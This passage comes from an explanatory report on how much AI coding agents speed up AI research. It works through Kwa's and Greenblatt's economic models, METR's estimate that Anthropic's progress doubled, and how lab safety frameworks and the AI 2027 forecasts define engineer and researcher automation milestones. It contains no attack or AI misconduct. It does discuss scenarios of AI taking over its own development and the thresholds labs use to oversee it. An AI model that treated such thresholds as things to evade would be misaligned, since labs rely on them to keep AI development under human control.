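Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, allows for this in a model of research at Anthropic. Kwa starts from the company's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code as before and estimates how much more research that implies. The model divides research into coding and everything else. Kwa assumes that AI speeds up only coding, and that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, which was roughly the median of the values that people Kwa asked considered reasonable.

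The simplest version uses a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

research output = (amount of code)^p × (amount of other work)^(1 − p)

Here p is coding's share of time before AI. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, which is the researcher uplift.

The result depends heavily on the time share. If coding took 55% of the time, as coding and debugging do in the invented project, the uplift would be 3.1. If it took 25%, the uplift would be 1.7. Kwa acknowledges that this number is very uncertain.

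Cobb-Douglas also builds in an assumption about how well code can substitute for other work. A researcher can sometimes write code instead of thinking, for instance by testing 50 versions of an idea rather than working out which is best. At other times, more code is useless until somebody has decided what to test. Kwa compares the two extremes to butter and margarine, which can replace each other, and left and right shoes, which can't.

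A more general formula, known as CES (constant elasticity of substitution), represents this with a number σ that is higher when code can more easily replace other work. If s is the coding uplift, the factor by which AI raises the amount of code a person produces per hour, then:

researcher uplift = [p × s^(σ − 1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(σ − 1))

As σ approaches 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas version. When σ is 0, it becomes the earlier speed-up formula, Amdahl's law, which is the extreme case in which code can't replace any other work. In that case, with half of the time spent on coding, research output could at most double. Code output could at most double too, because a researcher who used time well would not write code that the rest of the project couldn't use. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so Kwa rules this case out.

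### Why eight is a special case

Nobody outside Anthropic can observe the coding uplift directly, but the rise in total code limits its possible size. In Kwa's model, the rise equals s^σ divided by the researcher uplift to the power σ − 1. The table shows what an eightfold rise implies for three values of σ. Its last column applies the same formulas to the 45-fold rise that Anthropic reported for the third quarter, after Kwa's note came out.

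| σ | Coding uplift at 8 times the code | Share of time now spent on coding | Researcher uplift at 8 times | Researcher uplift at 45 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 | 12.2 |

Researchers who produce eight times as much code end up about 2.8 times as productive whether code is a good or poor substitute for other work, because two effects almost cancel out. If code is a poor substitute, people spend less time coding as it gets faster, so they must have become extremely fast to produce that much code. That frees most of their coding time for other work. If code is a good substitute, people spend more time coding, and a much smaller gain per hour explains the same output.

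The cancellation is a coincidence that depends on code output rising about eightfold. Kwa shows that, for values of σ near 1, the effect of σ on the uplift is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, where M is the factor by which code output rises and ln is the natural logarithm. This expression is zero when M is about 7.4. It is 0.08 when M is 8 and 3.4 when M is 45, so the estimate is about 40 times as sensitive to σ, which nobody has measured, when M is 45 as when it is 8.

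At 45 times the code, the two kinds of research clearly differ. If σ is 0.5, the other work limits researchers' uplift to at most 4, however fast they code. If σ is 2, they can keep replacing other work with code, so their output keeps growing as they code faster.

The lowest estimate for the third quarter would also require people to code about 550 times as fast, which is hard to believe. Kwa had already considered a coding uplift above 23 implausible for the second quarter, and used this to argue that σ was at least 0.5. By the same argument, it seems that either code replaces other work more easily than a σ of 0.5 implies, or many of the new lines are worth less than the old ones. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the third-quarter figure.

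### Whether the new code is worth as much

The calculation assumes that a line of code written in 2026 is equivalent to one written before AI. AI could also speed up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. Kwa tested a version in which, if low-stakes code became eight times as fast to write, high-stakes code would become only twice as fast. This lowered the estimated researcher uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.

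AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers who worked both with and without AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central estimate, which would cut the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. But Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times over the next two quarters, and the newer models did not seem much wordier than earlier ones. Kwa accepts, though, that code could become more bloated once people no longer have time to read it.

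Some of the new code does things that are barely worth doing. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws a map of the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Redwood Research made a similar objection in 2025, guessing that engineers might gain less than a factor of two even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

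Kwa replies that low-value code can't be worthless if people choose to spend time on it. Suppose AI lets a researcher write low-value code in one hour that would take 25 hours by hand. If the researcher sensibly spends an hour on this instead of writing important code by hand, the low-value code must be worth at least as much as one hour of important code. Each of the 25 hours is therefore worth at least 4% as much as an hour of important code, which is a very low minimum. Kwa also points out that the CES formula already reduces the value of extra code when other work is the bottleneck.

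That reply assumes that researchers spend their time sensibly, which may not be true. Coding with agents can be fun, and people who enjoy it may do more of it than their research needs. Kwa considers this plausible and expects the problem to grow as AI improves. A company can also have good reasons to write code that doesn't help research, such as features for paying customers. Kwa agrees that research at Anthropic would have sped up less if the gains were concentrated in jobs outside research.

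Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents was probably above 2, and that 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought that Kwa relied too much on a single metric. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 2.7, and the uplift estimate, which is its square root, falls from 2.8 to 1.6. Rush's figures are guesses, but they aren't extreme. But Kwa's model also leaves out all help with tasks other than coding. If AI made those tasks 1.3 times as fast, the original estimate would rise to 3.2.

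### Experiments also need computing power

More productive researchers still have to test their ideas on machines. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates the effect with another Cobb-Douglas formula:

speed of AI research = (labor)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

"Labor" here means how many times faster everyone at the company effectively works, including in meetings and while thinking. Such a speedup is worth much more than increasing the number of employees by the same factor, because more employees would have to coordinate and wait for one another.

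Research goes twice as fast if labor and computing power both double, but only about 1.8 times as fast if labor rises by a factor of 2.8 and computing power stays the same. To double the speed of research through labor alone, researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive. Kwa thinks this would basically require AI to automate more than 90% of coding.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents. The exponent for labor could plausibly be as low as 0.3, which would turn an uplift of 2.8 into 1.4, or as high as 0.7, which would turn it into 2.1. The formula is meant for increases of less than about 30 times. Beyond that, a shortage of computing power might limit research much more severely.

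Models also improve because labs train them with more computing power, and faster researchers don't increase this part of progress. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better methods and one third to larger training runs. By that estimate, research that goes 1.8 times as fast speeds up overall AI progress by a factor of about 1.5:

(2/3 × 1.8) + (1/3 × 1) ≈ 1.5

Greenblatt used these numbers in April 2026 to question Anthropic's account of its Mythos Preview model. Staff had estimated a fourfold productivity gain, and Anthropic said that doubling the pace of overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. In Greenblatt's model, an uplift of about 5x would be enough, and 40x, ten times the staff estimate, would speed up progress more than fivefold. Greenblatt thought the real uplift was only about 1.55x for all work and 1.75x for research engineering,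 and wanted Anthropic to explain how it had run the survey and reached its conclusion.

Limited computing power reduces the benefit of faster researchers, but research can still speed up as computing power grows. Kwa notes that computing power has been tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year even if labor stayed the same. Anyone measuring AI's contribution from the pace of progress therefore has to separate out the effect of added computing power.

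### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic tried to do this. METR looked at how quickly the finished models were improving and then considered why, rather than starting with tasks or code. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

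The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was about 2, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Lorica notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is much less certain, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

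Outsiders would have trouble repeating the measurement. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos and no change in the rate of progress before or after. The faster trend appears when the unreleased models are added.

Anthropic's estimates had been closer to METR's than its public statements suggested. In August it said publicly that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

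METR's result was well above what Greenblatt had predicted. In Greenblatt's April model, an uplift of 1.55 makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, and Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Either researchers had become far more productive than Greenblatt thought, or their productivity affects progress more than it does in the model.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues for the first explanation by working backward from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If AI roughly doubled overall progress without adding training compute, better methods must have arrived two to three times as fast. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding those methods, labor must have increased by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster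 progress also uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so keeping the pace takes more and more labor. Cotra therefore suggests that researchers might now need an uplift of about 10, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes a somewhat smaller acceleration of 1.7 to AI, which would require an uplift of about 3.7 in Greenblatt's model. The uplift estimates from METR's result therefore run from about 4 to 10, while a 45-fold rise in code implies 3.7 to 12.2. The overlap is reassuring, but both ranges are wide and come from similar economic formulas, so an error in those formulas could affect both.

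Higher benchmark scores also don't show which tasks AI sped up. Progress could double because engineers built experiments much faster, because AI helped scientists choose better ones, or for both reasons.

### Whether choosing the direction is the bottleneck

Forecasters disagree most about what happens when AI can do almost everything except decide what to work on. If the formula is right, still needing people for that decision would be a minor problem. Choosing the direction takes five of the invented project's 100 hours, so if AI did everything else instantly, research could go 20 times as fast.

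The main objection is that the value of the other 95 hours depends on those five. Suppose a lab can pursue 20 ideas a year and four of them succeed. AI speeds up the engineering so much that the lab can now pursue 100. It had already picked its most promising ideas, so the extra 80 produce only four more successes. The lab does five times as many projects but makes only twice as much progress, and picking better ideas might now be worth more to it than speeding up the engineering further.

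Anthropic responds to this objection by arguing that direction-setting won't hold research back very much. It argues that most progress is incremental and depends mainly on the tools and resources that determine how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly. Even if Claude never develops good research taste, people could spend most of their time on the small part of the work that requires it, and each of them could direct far more research than before. Anthropic also thinks AI may eventually acquire taste, as it did the ability to explain why a joke is funny.

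The point about incremental work applies more to small experiments than to large ones. A lab that can try every version of an idea in small experiments doesn't need to guess which is best, so agents can make up for mediocre judgment by running more tests. The lab can't do that with its largest training runs, where someone has to choose which of many small improvements to include. If progress mostly depends on how many experiments a lab can run, a shortage of computing power could also limit it before the choice of research direction does. Anthropic considers it possible, though unlikely, that the judgment that distinguishes a great researcher from a competent one can't come from more computing power and data.

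Evidence from Anthropic suggests that relying on people to set research direction has not prevented a large acceleration so far. Its Mythos Preview system card, quoted by Kwa, described the gains in April as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment." By October, METR estimated that progress had doubled, although people still made most decisions about what to pursue.

Faster engineering alone may not explain the whole speedup. If AI did all 70 hours of engineering in the invented project instantly, researchers would be 3.3 times as productive. In Greenblatt's model, overall progress would then be 1.6 times as fast, slightly below the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in every number. But since engineering at Anthropic still takes some time, AI was probably also helping with planning and interpretation,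 or replacing some of that work with cheap experiments.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, according to Lorica. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so readers can't check how METR assessed direction-setting.

### What experts expect

Experts already held very different views on bottlenecks in July 2025, when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a day-and-a-half workshop for people from frontier labs, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues report that participants often talked past one another because they had different models of how automation would proceed, and they describe four such models.

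| Model | What AI automates | What happens to research |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | A growing share, and eventually everything | Productivity rises to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times that of people alone |
| Fizzle | A growing share | Further improvements become too hard to find, and AI's abilities level off fairly early |
| Amdahl's law | Only some tasks, such as coding and running experiments | The remaining tasks limit the pace, and people stay closely involved |
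| Expanding pie | Many of today's tasks | Progress may be very fast but keeps requiring new kinds of human work |

Participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress toward AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while AI was still worse than people at some important tasks. They still broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments and companies should start preparing for one.

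Toner and colleagues doubted that new evidence would settle the disagreement in advance, because each side could explain away evidence for the other's view. In 2025, for example, models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the models to the computer. One side could also expect each newly automated task to help automate the next, while the other could reply that AI was only taking over tasks that were unusually easy to describe and check.

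METR's assessment makes an early fizzle less likely, since Anthropic's progress had sped up rather than leveled off by October 2026. It is much weaker evidence for choosing among the other three models, because all of them allow for a doubling. A better test will be possible when engineering takes almost no human time. If Amdahl's law is the right model, speeding up engineering further will then add almost nothing, and the pace of research will stop increasing unless AI also takes over planning, interpretation and the choice of direction.

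## How milestones divide the engineer's work from the scientist's

A forecast of when AI will do all the engineering at a frontier lab needs a definition of engineering. Labs and forecasters have written several definitions, and an AI system can satisfy one while falling well short of another. Most name a job, such as a mid-career research engineer, or a pace of progress. Few list tasks, so readers have to infer which ones AI would have to do.

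### Definitions that name a job

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety policy, sets two levels for AI that speeds up AI research, a lower one called High and an upper one called Critical. A model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant," compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research and development, and one sign of this would be "a superhuman research-scientist agent." At least in name, High is an engineer milestone and Critical is a scientist milestone. OpenAI must tighten its security at High, and at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

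OpenAI defines High by a model's effect rather than by a set of abilities. A model could reach it without completing any engineering task alone, if it sped up researchers' own work enough. OpenAI doesn't quantify how much a mid-career assistant would help.

OpenAI also has two public goals. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes Sam Altman as saying in October 2025 that the company might have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. When OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal on time, it defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it did not specify a success rate.

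OpenAI is vaguer about its 2028 goal, an automated researcher that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, explains that such a system could set its own research questions and would need less human input. That would make it a scientist in the usual sense. But this is Kahn's explanation, and OpenAI's own wording would also fit a system that does excellent research on questions people give it.

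Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy defined its milestone by seniority, as AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its record of changes to the policy that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. The staff survey that METR criticized was part of that judgment.

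Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Under the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one way for AI to cross the threshold is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The standard of comparison thus changed from the company's most junior researcher to its whole research staff. The policy names both job titles but sets no separate milestone for either, though it says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

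Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar threshold for AI that can do the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities," for about the same total cost. "Any" could mean every such team or at least one. AI might replace a team that only cleans training data, for example, years before it could replace one that invents model designs. Google probably means every team, because it recommends stronger security at this threshold than at any other in the framework.

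### Definitions that name a pace

All three labs also have thresholds that depend on how fast AI improves. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it produces an improvement as large as the one between two earlier OpenAI models, o1 and o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Google has a lower threshold for AI that has helped speed up progress "substantially" from historical rates, but does not say by how much.

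The other way to cross Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, observed or expected. Automated research or engineering must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, a lab normally triples its computing power in a year and makes each unit of it three times as effective, a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, the lab would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain rather than an 18-fold one.

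Some readers had thought Anthropic might mean doubling its researchers' productivity. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the progress of AI's abilities, which is much harder.

A milestone defined by the pace of progress doesn't depend on which tasks AI does. AI could double the pace by writing code faster or by choosing better experiments. The choice of definition makes a large difference at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, which is close to the doubling that the policy describes. Replacing the whole research staff was much further off, since in the company's own index for August, AI led 26% of the work and was in sole charge of none.

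### Definitions that name tasks

The most explicit lists come from forecasters. In April 2025, a group of them published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. Its first milestone is the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as AI that does the coding tasks in AI research, including implementing experiments but not coming up with ideas or setting priorities.

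*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides all research on AI software into two activities. Experiment implementation is coding, running and monitoring experiments, and experiment selection is producing ideas, ranking them and interpreting the results. The scenario's first milestone, the superhuman coder, has to match the best people at implementation. The second, the superhuman AI researcher, has to match the best human researcher at both activities.

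Both milestones also require the AI to do a very large amount of work. With 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 coding agents for every human research engineer, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Together, the agents would do at least 900 times the engineers' combined work. Kokotajlo and Lifland count 30 agents per researcher, not per research engineer. A lab with 200 researchers, 80 of them engineers, would therefore need to run 6,000 agents under their definition, compared with 2,400 if only engineers are counted.

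AI Futures (2025), a later forecasting model from some of the same people, has a weaker first milestone, the automated coder. This is AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, again using 5% of the company's computing power. It only has to match the productivity of human coders working without AI, so its output could be as little as 1/900 of the superhuman coder's.

The later model also treats coding and research taste as separate skills. Taste covers setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. A superhuman AI researcher in this model must qualify as an automated coder and have as much taste as a company would have if all its researchers were as good as its best one. It gets 1% of the company's computing power to match that taste, less than the coder gets, because people now spend more labor on coding than on selecting experiments.

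### Which tasks count

In the table, "yes" means the definition names the task or a job that requires it. "No" means the definition leaves the task to people, and a dash means the definition does neither. Managing compute means deciding which projects get machine time, while keeping the machines working counts as running experiments.

| Milestone | Coding | Debugging | Running experiments | Managing compute | Planning experiments | Choosing directions | Interpreting results | Communication |
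|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AI Futures) | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | No | No | – |
| Superhuman coder (*AI 2027*) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | No | No | – |
| High (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Research intern (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | No | – | – |
| Entry-level researcher (Anthropic, until February 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
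| Automated researcher (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Any team of researchers (Google) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All research staff (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Superhuman AI researcher (*AI 2027*) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
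| Critical (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries are debatable. OpenAI's High level has three yeses because its definition uses the words "research engineer," although a model only needs to have the same effect as one to reach it. Thresholds about the pace of progress would have a dash in every column.

The definitions appear to treat coding and debugging the same way, but they differ on interpreting results. Anthropic's entry-level researcher has to interpret results, while neither coder does. None of the first five milestones makes clear who plans experiments. The two coder definitions exclude choosing an experiment but don't mention working out what to compare or what would count as success. In the invented sparse-attention project, that work takes ten hours, twice as long as choosing the direction.

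### The same system, different verdicts

The definitions require quite different amounts of work on that 100-hour project. A superhuman coder would clearly have to do 60 hours: 25 of coding, 15 of launching and watching runs, and 20 of debugging crashes and a stalled run. The other ten hours of debugging, spent finding out why the new model is less accurate than expected, might count as interpretation, which the definition leaves to scientists. If watching and rescuing runs isn't part of a coding job, an automated coder might need to do only 40 hours: the 25 of coding and the 15 spent debugging code that crashes before training.

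To meet Anthropic's entry-level researcher milestone, an AI would probably have to do 85 of the 100 hours of work, everything except choosing the direction and planning the experiment. Milestones that require a complete researcher cover all 100 hours.

OpenAI's intern could also do the work that follows the planning, but perhaps only in pieces. If "a few days" means three eight-hour days, someone would have to divide the remaining 85 hours into at least four well-defined tasks. This would add work for the person in charge, who would need to know early on what the later tasks will be.

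Three hypothetical AI systems show how much the verdicts can differ. The first, an engineer, matches a lab's staff on all 70 hours of coding, debugging and runs, but cannot tell what a result means for the research. The second, a generalist, can do any part of the project, including interpretation, if someone specifies it and it would take a person no more than three days. The third, an adviser, chooses and interprets experiments better than any human researcher but writes unreliable code.

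| Milestone | Engineer | Generalist | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| OpenAI's research intern | Probably passes | Passes | Fails |
| Anthropic's entry-level researcher | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| OpenAI's High level | Probably passes | Might pass | Might pass |
| Anthropic's doubled pace | Might pass | Might pass | Might pass |

The generalist does not qualify as an automated coder because it would also have to maintain large systems over months, as a lab's coding staff do. The adviser might speed up research more than either of the others, but it can't code well enough to count as a superhuman AI researcher in the later forecasting model.

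OpenAI similarly announced its research intern in September 2026, although GPT-6 Astra's debugging score was still below the indicative threshold for High. The research intern standard therefore seems easier to meet than the mid-career research engineer standard, even though the word "research" might suggest the opposite.

Whether AI meets a milestone can also depend on its cost. AI that could do every researcher's work at three times the cost would meet Anthropic's condition but not Google's.

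### Debugging that needs a hypothesis

Most of the definitions treat debugging as part of coding, and coding as engineering. Chan and colleagues put writing and debugging code under designing experiments, a stage many people would assign to scientists. Neither approach makes clear how to classify a bug that someone can find only by forming a theory and testing it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe research as a large loop made of smaller loops. In a small loop, a person thinks of a feature, drafts it, runs the code, sees whether it works and tries again. By this account, both engineers and scientists form hypotheses and interpret results, but engineers do so about the program and scientists about the research question. A superhuman coder would handle the small loops, and people would handle the large one.

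This works well for a crash, but less well for the sparse-attention model's unexpected loss of accuracy, because nobody knows at first whether the code or the idea is at fault. If the researcher finds a mistake in the code, the time was spent on debugging, but if the code turns out to be correct, the same work has produced a scientific finding.

A lab therefore has to assign the job before it can tell which of these hours will be engineering and which will be science. An AI that handles only the engineering would have to recognize when the problem is no longer a bug and hand it back. If it can do that reliably, it already has some of the judgment that, under the definitions, only scientists need.

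### Who decides how to use the machines

Managing compute is split between an engineer, who schedules jobs and keeps the machines busy, and someone near the top of the lab's hierarchy, who decides which projects get the machines. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a typical lab in which most computing power goes to one large training run and several teams share the rest, but they don't say who divides up the computing power.

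The gap matters most for Google's threshold. AI could do the work of every research team without deciding how much computing power each team gets, because no single team makes that decision. Anthropic's condition covers only research scientists and research engineers, so it has the same weakness if executives make the decision.

A company that uses AIs as researchers would also have to judge whether the next 1% of its computing power should go to more agents or to more experiments. The forecasters simply assume that it will devote 5% to coding agents and 1% to research taste. No human researcher's job in 2024 included that choice, so a milestone based on those jobs can omit it even if it covers everything the researchers did.

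### Interpreting results in the first milestone

Kokotajlo and Lifland exclude interpretation from their first milestone because interpreting results helps determine which experiment comes next. In their ladder, Toner and colleagues reserve only unexpected results for the scientist. This is closer to how people work, but whether a result is unexpected depends on what someone predicted.

The coder's work requires more interpretation than the short definition suggests. Lifland and Jurkovic list abilities that AI would need after mastering short, tidy programming tests. It would have to work in codebases of more than 500,000 lines, handle several interdependent projects, and work without ready-made tests from "only a vague high-level description" of what the project should deliver. Such an AI must decide for itself whether its program does what the scientist wanted.

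In the invented project, a superhuman coder should therefore be able to verify that the new attention mechanism works correctly and report how much computation it saves, but it might not be able to judge whether the saving is worth the lost accuracy. The ten hours of interpretation include both the measurement and the judgment. A definition could assign measurement to the first milestone and the final judgment to the second, but no published definition does so explicitly.

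### Task, seniority or length

The two milestones can differ by kind of task, as they do in *AI 2027*, or by the seniority of the person AI would replace. OpenAI's "intern" and "mid-career" are levels of seniority, as was Anthropic's "entry-level." Milestones based on seniority mix engineering and research at every level.

OpenAI's definition of an intern also uses task length. Task length appeals to forecasters because they can extrapolate it, but the length that corresponds to a given job is very uncertain. Lifland and Jurkovic agreed on the definition of a superhuman coder, but their estimates of how long a task it would need to be able to complete differed about 80-fold. Lifland's central estimate was ten years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half, measured in human working time on an extension of METR's tests with an 80% success rate.

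Task length also fails to predict which of the invented project's tasks AI would take over first. People still choose the direction while agents write most of the code, even though choosing the direction takes five hours in the project and coding takes 25. If length determined the order, AI that could manage only one-day tasks would take over choosing the direction, the scientist's most distinctive job, before coding. It might be better to count the time until the results are in as part of the choice, but its length would then depend on the speed of the experiments as well as the difficulty of the decision.

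### The case for two milestones

Separate milestones make the most sense if AI acquires the engineer's skills well before the scientist's. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected this because AI has far more existing code to learn from than records of choosing experiments, and because programs are easier to check than research decisions. They considered four ways the first superhuman coder might compare with a superhuman AI researcher.

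| Possibility | Probability | Time people would need to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The coder is already a superhuman researcher, or very nearly | 15% | None |
| It needs new training tasks that cost no more computing power than the coder's | 25% | About 2 years |
| It needs new training tasks that cost much more | 30% | About 5 years |
| It needs a scientific advance, such as learning from much less data | 30% | About 5 years |

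The times assume that only people do the research and that computing power stays the same. The forecasters acknowledge that the probabilities are mostly informed intuition.

The milestones might also have very different effects. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that superhuman coders would make AI software progress five times as fast as it would be without AI, and superhuman researchers 25 times as fast. AI Futures argues that after coding is automated, further improvements in coding matter less and less because computing power for experiments runs short. Better research taste still helps because it gets more out of each experiment. Measuring taste separately from coding would therefore help show whether an intelligence explosion is close.

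A separate engineer milestone can also serve as a warning. OpenAI says that by the time a model reaches High, the company should have made significant progress on the security and safety research that Critical would require. A lab with only the Critical milestone might start that work too late.

The first milestone gives less warning the faster AI closes the gap to the next one. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central estimate of that time falls from years to about four months when superhuman coders help with the work. Four months is useful to a lab that already has a plan, but it is very little time to develop new security.

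The expected order is also partly a matter of definition. A superhuman AI researcher has to be able to code, so it can't arrive before the superhuman coder. If AI developed excellent taste first, like the invented adviser, forecasters would record no milestone until it learned to code, and would then record both at once. They would therefore learn little about which skill was harder from seeing the coder arrive first, unless they also had a milestone for taste alone.

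The skills may also be less separate than the milestones' names suggest. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least as much research taste as the median researcher at a frontier lab, although their definition doesn't require any. Later tests fit that expectation. Claude Opus 5.5 already does better than human experts at choosing small experiments and learning from them, while people still supervise nearly all the engineering at Anthropic. The evidence that AI can choose good large projects is much weaker, so "taste" may include skills that AI will acquire years apart.

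### The case for one continuous scale

The alternative is to treat automation as a matter of degree. Chan and colleagues describe a range from AI suggesting hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers doing everything. Epoch AI's ratings from 0 to 5 apply the same idea to each task. This approach suits labs where most people do both engineering and research, whatever their titles.

A scale also avoids arguments about whether AI has reached a threshold. Anthropic had trouble with the entry-level threshold because it had to answer yes or no about a model that could do some of a junior researcher's work very well and some of it badly. Rating each task would have let the company report both, though the ratings would also have been subjective.

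METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a forecast that uses a single scale rather than treating research taste and software engineering as separate skills. One reason for preferring a simpler model is that the AI Futures forecast is extremely sensitive to assumptions about the length of tasks. Changing how much easier or harder each further doubling of that length becomes could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR suggests that even rough estimates of how much AI speeds up research might narrow the range considerably.

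METR acknowledges that the model is too simple to forecast how fast AI will improve after it automates research, because that depends on how good AI's research taste becomes. The model can forecast only when AI will automate research, and that forecast still needs a cutoff, which here is 99% automation.

The line between the jobs keeps moving, which is perhaps the best argument for a scale. An engineer in 2026 may spend the day supervising agents, a task that hardly existed in 2024, so AI that could do everything the 2024 engineer did might still be unable to replace the 2026 engineer.

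Some definitions deal with this by fixing a starting point. OpenAI compares its High threshold with how its researchers worked in 2024, and AI Futures compares its coder with people who use no AI. Anthropic and Google refer to replacing their staff without specifying a year, so their thresholds presumably change as the staff's work does. A fixed starting point keeps the milestone stable, but it becomes harder to apply as fewer researchers remember how long a project took without agents.

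Defenders of separate milestones can reply that a safety policy needs points at which the lab must act, because a gradual rise in automation does not show when to tighten security. Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace suggests a compromise, since it is a fixed point on a continuous measure. The company could add more such points and require stronger precautions at each one.

The AI Futures model already combines the two approaches by letting coding and taste improve continuously and marking a few important levels. But some items on a task list, such as planning the details of an experiment, dividing computing power among projects and explaining results to colleagues, don't clearly belong to either skill. Forecasters could instead track each of Epoch AI's six categories and define milestones as combinations of levels. For example, the engineer's milestone could require AI to lead in Build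 and Run, and the scientist's could require it to lead in Decide, Design and Analyze as well.
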